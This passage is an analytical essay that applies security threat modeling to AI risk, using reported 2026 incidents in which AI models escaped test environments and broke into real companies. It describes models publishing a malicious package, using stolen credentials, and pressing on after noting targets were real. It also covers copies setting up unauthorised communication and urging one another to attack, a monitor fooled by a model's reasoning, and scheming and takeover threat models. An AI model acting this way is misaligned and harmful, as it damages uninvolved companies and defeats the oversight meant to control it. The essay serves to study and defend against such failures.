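In July, OpenAI became the first company to disclose such an incident. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. In August, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, though they reportedly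 took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

The models got out in different ways. OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, whereas configuration errors had left Anthropic's and Meta's connected to it, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's test also seems to have been badly configured. The security firm Irregular ran that test and had also built the environments that Anthropic's models got out of.

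Anthropic has published the most detail about how its models behaved, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had asked them to find a secret on a fictional company's computers and told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, broke in and accessed several hundred rows of customer or business data in the company's live database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used one victim's credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped when it identified the target as real.

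These failures are easier to understand as mistakes about a trust boundary. Anthropic had run the tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. It had also switched off the safeguards that its public models have, to measure what the models could do. Everything inside the test was fictional, so there seemed to be nothing worth stealing. The boundary protected Anthropic's assets from its own models, but nobody had checked whether the test could reach anyone else's.

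The affected companies were not on anyone's list of assets. They didn't know that a test was under way, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic concluded that developers need to "change how we model such threats", because a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive. In the format of the bank's threat model, the tests were safe only on the condition that the environment had no route to the internet. Anthropic told the models that this condition held, when somebody should have been verifying it.

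It is harder to say who the attacker was. No human wanted to harm these companies. Anthropic had given its models a fictional target, but its prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. The attacker's identity hardly matters for the victims, because Claude got in through weak passwords and other common flaws, and any ordinary threat model already covers a stranger on the internet who tries those. For Anthropic, the model was more like an insider, but an insider programme mainly protects the organisation that granted the access, and the victims here were other companies. Ngo's "misaligned coalition" doesn't fit either, since nobody was trying to grab power.

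The OpenAI case is closer to the usual idea of an insider because the company was also a victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's models read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Nadella's rule that controls should sit outside the model is sound, but a model may still be able to access them.

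### Reckless, but not hiding

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September 2026, it withdrew that explanation and attributed the break-ins partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning that dismissed inconvenient evidence.

Its researchers reached this view by replaying the Mythos 5 incident. When they showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of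 these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic built the models itself, although it has given METR access for an independent investigation. The finding also doesn't cover a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic promises to analyse that case too in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

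A threat model that presumes intent would have led investigators to look for the wrong signs. They expect a disloyal employee to cover his tracks, and these models didn't. Deterrence would have failed for a similar reason. Shlegeris expects a scheming AI to fear discovery, as an employee does, because its developer could then take away its access. That threat gives a developer some leverage over a model with long-term plans, but little over one that is only trying to finish its task.

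Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, another Claude model used mainly to look for sabotage, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

This favours the broader definition that Pistillo and colleagues use, in which an insider can do harm without meaning to. Nadella's version also allows for harm without malice, but "mistake" is too mild a word for a model that notes a target may be real and carries on. Setting alignment aside also misses that the same hole in a boundary is much more dangerous with some models than with others. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for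 Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct when they concluded that it was simulated.

Developers also need to consider intent when they choose a remedy. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. An instruction to deal only with the systems named in its task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Clear instructions are therefore a real but short-lived defence against a reckless model, whereas a malicious model would only learn from them what it had to get around.

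### Copies that fail together

Banks ask for two signatures on large payments because two employees are unlikely to both be dishonest. Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 is dishonest and the two signers are chosen at random. If one signer's honesty is independent of the other's, the chance that both are dishonest is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose an AI model prepares the payment and a second copy of the same model reviews it. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is disloyal, and its copies always fail together, the chance that both fail is still 1 in 1,000, so the second signature adds no protection.

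Using more copies of an AI model doesn't help either. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, a bank with 1,000 employees should expect about one disloyal employee. If the bank instead uses 1,000 identical copies of a model with the same 0.1% chance, there is a 99.9% chance that none are disloyal and a 0.1% chance that all of them are. Shlegeris considers this a crucial difference from human insiders. A large company is very unlikely to have spies as 90% of its employees, but an AI model could quite plausibly scheme consistently wherever it runs. Asking a random colleague to review each change works well in a company with few spies, but he thinks it is useless against such a model.

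Real copies are somewhere between these extremes. In all four runs where Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Yet the copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence piece by piece were far better at recognising real systems than the copy busy with the task. A reviewer with the same weights can apparently catch a bias that built up during the work, provided it doesn't read the same justifications first. It would help much less against a disloyal aim that every copy shared.

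Nadella recommends using different models so that none verifies its own work. This should help, but different models aren't fully independent. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, most of the 16 models misbehaved under the same pressure, even though they came from competing companies. If the reviewing model fails in even a tenth of the cases where the authoring model does, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the bank's figure for two independent employees.

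Copies can also make each other's behaviour worse. OpenAI found that during the July incident, its models had set up unauthorised ways to communicate and had begun to adopt one another's goals. When one copy stopped because it doubted that it should attack Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead.

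## Listing points of attack, and harms with no single attacker

The bank's team could rely on its list of seventeen combinations because it knew what each part of its system was supposed to do, but an AI developer knows far less about the inside of a model.

### Why lists work for ordinary software

SQL injection exploits an unexpected interaction between two parts that engineers understand well, a website and its database. The website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database return other people's records. Once engineers have seen this attack, they can search for every other place where the site builds commands the same way.

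Security testers can also demonstrate an attack. If a tester retrieves a stranger's bank balance, people can agree that the bank's guarantee has failed without sharing the tester's theories about software. Confirmed attacks can then be catalogued. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts real attackers' techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

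With a catalogue like this, analysts can estimate a risk step by step. Suppose a thief has to trick an employee into revealing a password, pass a second identity check, and move the money before an alarm goes off. If the chances of these steps succeeding are 30%, 10% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier steps worked, the whole attack has a 0.6% chance of success (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006).

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) accepts this method for cyber misuse, where ATT&CK supplies the steps and decades of records give analysts a basis for the numbers. The paper rejects the method for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or halt an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Nobody has established a way to divide the path to that state into steps. No catastrophic case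 has happened, so there is no base rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to replace one.

The missing base rate might not matter much by itself. Engineers combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of reactor accidents that have never happened, but they can do this only because they know what the pumps and valves do.

### Few parts and no agreed test

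Shlegeris doubts that AI has parts of this kind. In his essay for Redwood Research, he says the main difference between computer security and preventing AI takeover is that an AI deployment has far fewer moving parts than ordinary software, and people understand them far less. For example, a language model might do something bad after reading a string of gibberish that looks like broken code. An engineer can draw the model as one box on a diagram, but has no smaller parts inside the box to check.

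This is truer of the model than of the rest of the system. An agent that reads email, runs programs and asks staff for approval is connected to many familiar components. Any list of points of attack would include weak passwords, such as those Claude used in the 2026 break-ins. Such a list can therefore cover many of the ways an AI could do damage, but very little of what might lead it to try.

Pope raises a different objection, that alignment researchers can't agree on what counts as a break. People in computer security can easily check whether they have broken something, but when someone publishes a result in alignment, he says, everyone disagrees about how to interpret it. In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness and rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope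 doubts Hibbard's plan would work but denies that this reply refutes it. The reply assumes that a trained AI will try to maximise its reward, while Pope thinks rewards mainly shape how an AI thinks.

Researchers used to rely almost entirely on arguments in disputes like that one. They now have real incidents too, but even when everyone agrees on what a model did, its developer may change its mind about why, as Anthropic did about the break-ins. A catalogue could have recorded those break-ins correctly from the start and still have given the wrong cause, and a developer needs to know the correct cause to prevent the next one.

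### Blacklists and how to extend them

The security specialist who writes as elspood has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, and thinks blacklists are useless but that people should make them anyway. Elspood's example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types a small program into a website's form and other visitors' browsers run it. Elspood tested the same organisation every year and reported the same flaw in the same form. The organisation's developers kept adding filters for the latest attack, so an attacker only had to write one the filters didn't cover.

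The correct fix was to encode the site's output, converting special characters so that a browser displays them instead of running them. This works even against attacks nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. But the software industry found it only after trying many bad fixes, which is why elspood still wants people to keep lists. Enough examples of one kind of failure may show what they have in common.

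Even in web security this has worked only partly. After many years, elspood could find fixes that prevent a whole class of flaw for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Some of these fixes left developers no opportunity to make the mistake. For example, buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, disappeared from web applications once developers no longer managed memory directly. AI developers can restrict an agent's tools in the same way, but they can't remove every risky ability from a model they want to be generally capable.

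According to elspood, alignment researchers probably won't get several real examples of each kind of failure to learn from, because the first could kill everyone. This worry is reasonable for catastrophic failures, since researchers would have to guess which lessons from small failures still apply, but it is too pessimistic about the failures of current models, which developers have survived and studied in detail.

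Security practitioners usually respond to an incomplete list by adding to it. Software teams that worked with elspood had to think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature. For the bank's app, one way might be to send somebody minus $100 and see whether the sender receives $100.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) extends the list for AI. Ordinary software treats outside text as data, but a language model may treat it as an instruction, so every email or web page that an agent reads becomes a point of attack. Microsoft also adds users' safety, their trust in the system, and the later effects of an agent's actions to the list of assets.

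Microsoft says older threat models often leave out harms to people that involve no break-in. These include relying too much on incorrect answers, losing trust, having biases reinforced, and acting on advice that is persuasive but wrong. An attacker might exploit any of these, but they can also happen without one. A customer who believes a wrong answer from the bank's chatbot about a mortgage can lose more money than one whose password is stolen.

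Microsoft advises teams to rank these risks by impact alone, instead of multiplying impact by likelihood. If people use a system a billion times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about a thousand times a day. That is a reason to count uses as well, but ranking by impact alone makes sense when nobody can estimate the likelihood.

Microsoft admits that no team can anticipate every misuse or unexpected behaviour, and tells teams to limit how far a failure can spread. It overstates how new this advice is when it claims that traditional threat modeling assumes teams can remove risks completely. The bank's threat model, for example, explicitly left compromised phones unprotected. Microsoft also suggests writing down what the system must never do. Like output encoding, such a rule can work even if nobody has listed the attacks, as long as something outside the model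 enforces it.

### When nothing breaks

Carlucci and colleagues looked for risks that might not start with an attack or a broken part. They modelled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software, with monitoring, human review and restrictions on what the agent could run already in place. They then applied three methods from safety engineering, whose practitioners in aviation and chemical plants have long known that accidents can happen even when every component works.

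The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which is for systems that exist mainly on paper. The analyst works through a description of who controls what and looks for people, powers and information that are missing. Carlucci and colleagues wrote such a description from the laws AI companies have to follow and the safety frameworks they have published. The description had 21 rows, and they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it.

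The documents named no one to carry out four control actions: maintaining access policy, assessing and summarising catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They named someone who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but no one who could reduce it. The companies may well have people in these roles without saying so publicly. But an outsider can't check whether a safeguard will work without knowing who is supposed to use it.

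In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts diagram a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider what would happen if a controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or ended it too soon or too late. For example, a safety team might be too late in ordering an agent to shut down because a warning was stuck in a queue or the order needed approval. OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal coding agents. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, even if the monitor, the safety team and the shutdown command all worked.

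FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is for finding trouble that builds up from ordinary variations in people's work. Over several months, staff might grant a few exceptions to the agent's restrictions, delete alerts that never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of reviewers. Each decision is sensible, but the same pressures weaken every safeguard at once, so the safeguards no longer make up for each other's failures. Carlucci and colleagues found three other patterns:

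- The company upgrades the agent overnight, but its monitoring is still set up for the old model.
- The agent's code gradually fills the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code, and checks whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently.

Something close to the last pattern has already happened with an AI reviewer, the Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's justifications.

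These methods also produce lists. An STPA diagram, for example, contains a limited number of commands to check. But Carlucci and colleagues accept that another analyst could draw a different diagram from the same documents and find different hazards. The bank can compare its diagram with the software it runs, but an outside analyst of an AI company has to trust published descriptions. This is a particular problem for FRAM, which is meant for observing how people actually work.

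For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues neither rank their hazards nor claim that they occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest some candidates, which may have skewed what they considered. A more important limit for a misaligned AI is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it suits a careless agent better than one that adapts to avoid being caught.

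### Harm when every step is authorised

A bank can collapse without an attack, a software bug or a clerk's mistake. If enough customers believe it is about to fail, their withdrawals make it fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this old example from sociology to show that beliefs can make themselves true. The example is also a problem for threat modeling, because every withdrawal is legitimate and the bank's server should allow it.

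Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that AI policy was neglecting harms of this kind. People usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one disputed interpretation, helped cause the war.

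AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country is less likely to attack if its enemy could still strike back afterwards. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, each side might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then make war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process with no attacker and no breach. It argues that small improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People exert some of this influence explicitly, in ways such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies need them to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to serve them.

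Suppose banks replace their loan officers with AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Human inspectors can't keep up with the number of decisions, so the regulator uses AI too. Legislators then rely on AI to explain what the regulator's AI is doing. The loan officers who could have refused to apply an unfair rule are gone. Someone with the authority approved each change, and each may have been an improvement. After twenty years, though, people who dislike the lending rules might find that nobody in the system understands the rules well enough to change them, or needs to listen to the people who object.

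Most of a threat model stays blank for this example:

| Field | The bank's payment app | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Money and account records | People's ability to change how institutions work |
| Adversary | Criminals on the internet | Blank |
| Trust boundary | Between the phone and the server | Blank, because people hand over each task knowingly |
| Attack surface | The login page, the help desk and so on | Blank |
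| Guarantee | Only the account holder can move money | Blank, because nobody is in a position to give one |
| Exclusions | Phones that an attacker controls | Blank, because there is no guarantee to limit |

The asset, human control, is the easiest of these to name. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes relying on AI from losing control to it. People delegate decisions all the time and can take them back, but the existential danger comes when they permanently lose any realistic means of challenging decisions and changing the arrangements.

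But nobody can measure this ability the way a bank counts its money. The nearest measurements concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time in user feedback data, although the cause is unclear. Someone who sends their partner a message written by a chatbot has given up some judgement, but this shows little about whether a country could still take back control of its banking rules.

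Carlucci and colleagues don't fill the blanks either, because they limit their analysis to the developer. They include the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure, but treat losing control over critical infrastructure or the whole planet as a loss for society. They say that combining the two would make the analysis too diffuse to act on. An analyst could apply STPA to a whole society, but would have to specify who has the power to give the command to stop.

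### Disputes about structural risk

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the conflicts and political movements that might slow or reverse it. This is a good reason not to treat the process as inevitable. But a strike is much less effective when the employer doesn't need the strikers, so people would have to resist while institutions still depend on them.

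Matthew Barnett questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he notes that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who could keep changing the rules. The comparison is weaker if nobody can change the rules after humans lose power.

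Others accept that these harms exist but question whether structural risk is a separate category. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, structure is mainly a perspective that people can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. For example, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the crash was an accident with a structural cause. The car had detected her in time to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. One co-author later found even this vocabulary confusing, and preferred to say that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them.

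Calling a harm "structural" may also excuse the people responsible too easily. In a discussion under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talking about accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

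Treating structure as a perspective is useful because an ordinary threat model can then include some of it. Uber's engineers could have written that the car was safe as long as the emergency brake stayed on, then listed who might want to turn it off and why. This works when a company has a safeguard to protect, but it doesn't help with the lending example, where nobody switches anything off.

### Preparing without naming an attacker

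Governments reduced the danger of bank runs without knowing who would start one. Deposit insurance promises customers their money if the bank fails, so they have less reason to rush to withdraw it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence and want much more of it for AI. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't think society can rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

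*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) already contrasted resilience with the many approaches that look for dangerous capabilities and change how developers build or release AI systems. Resilience also has a political advantage, since it doesn't require governments to restrict what companies can release. But governments have been reluctant to invest in it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*.

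Resilience works best against sudden shocks. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is safer whether a criminal, a misaligned AI or a faulty update shuts them down. A gradual loss of human influence is harder to plan for, because safeguards can depend on that influence. Deposit insurance, for example, works only while the government still has reason to pay depositors. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they expect the slow pace of organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. That would leave time to prepare, but the same institutions would have to prepare while handing more of their work to AI. A regulator could start by having its staff do one of its AI's tasks for a month each year, to find out whether they still can.
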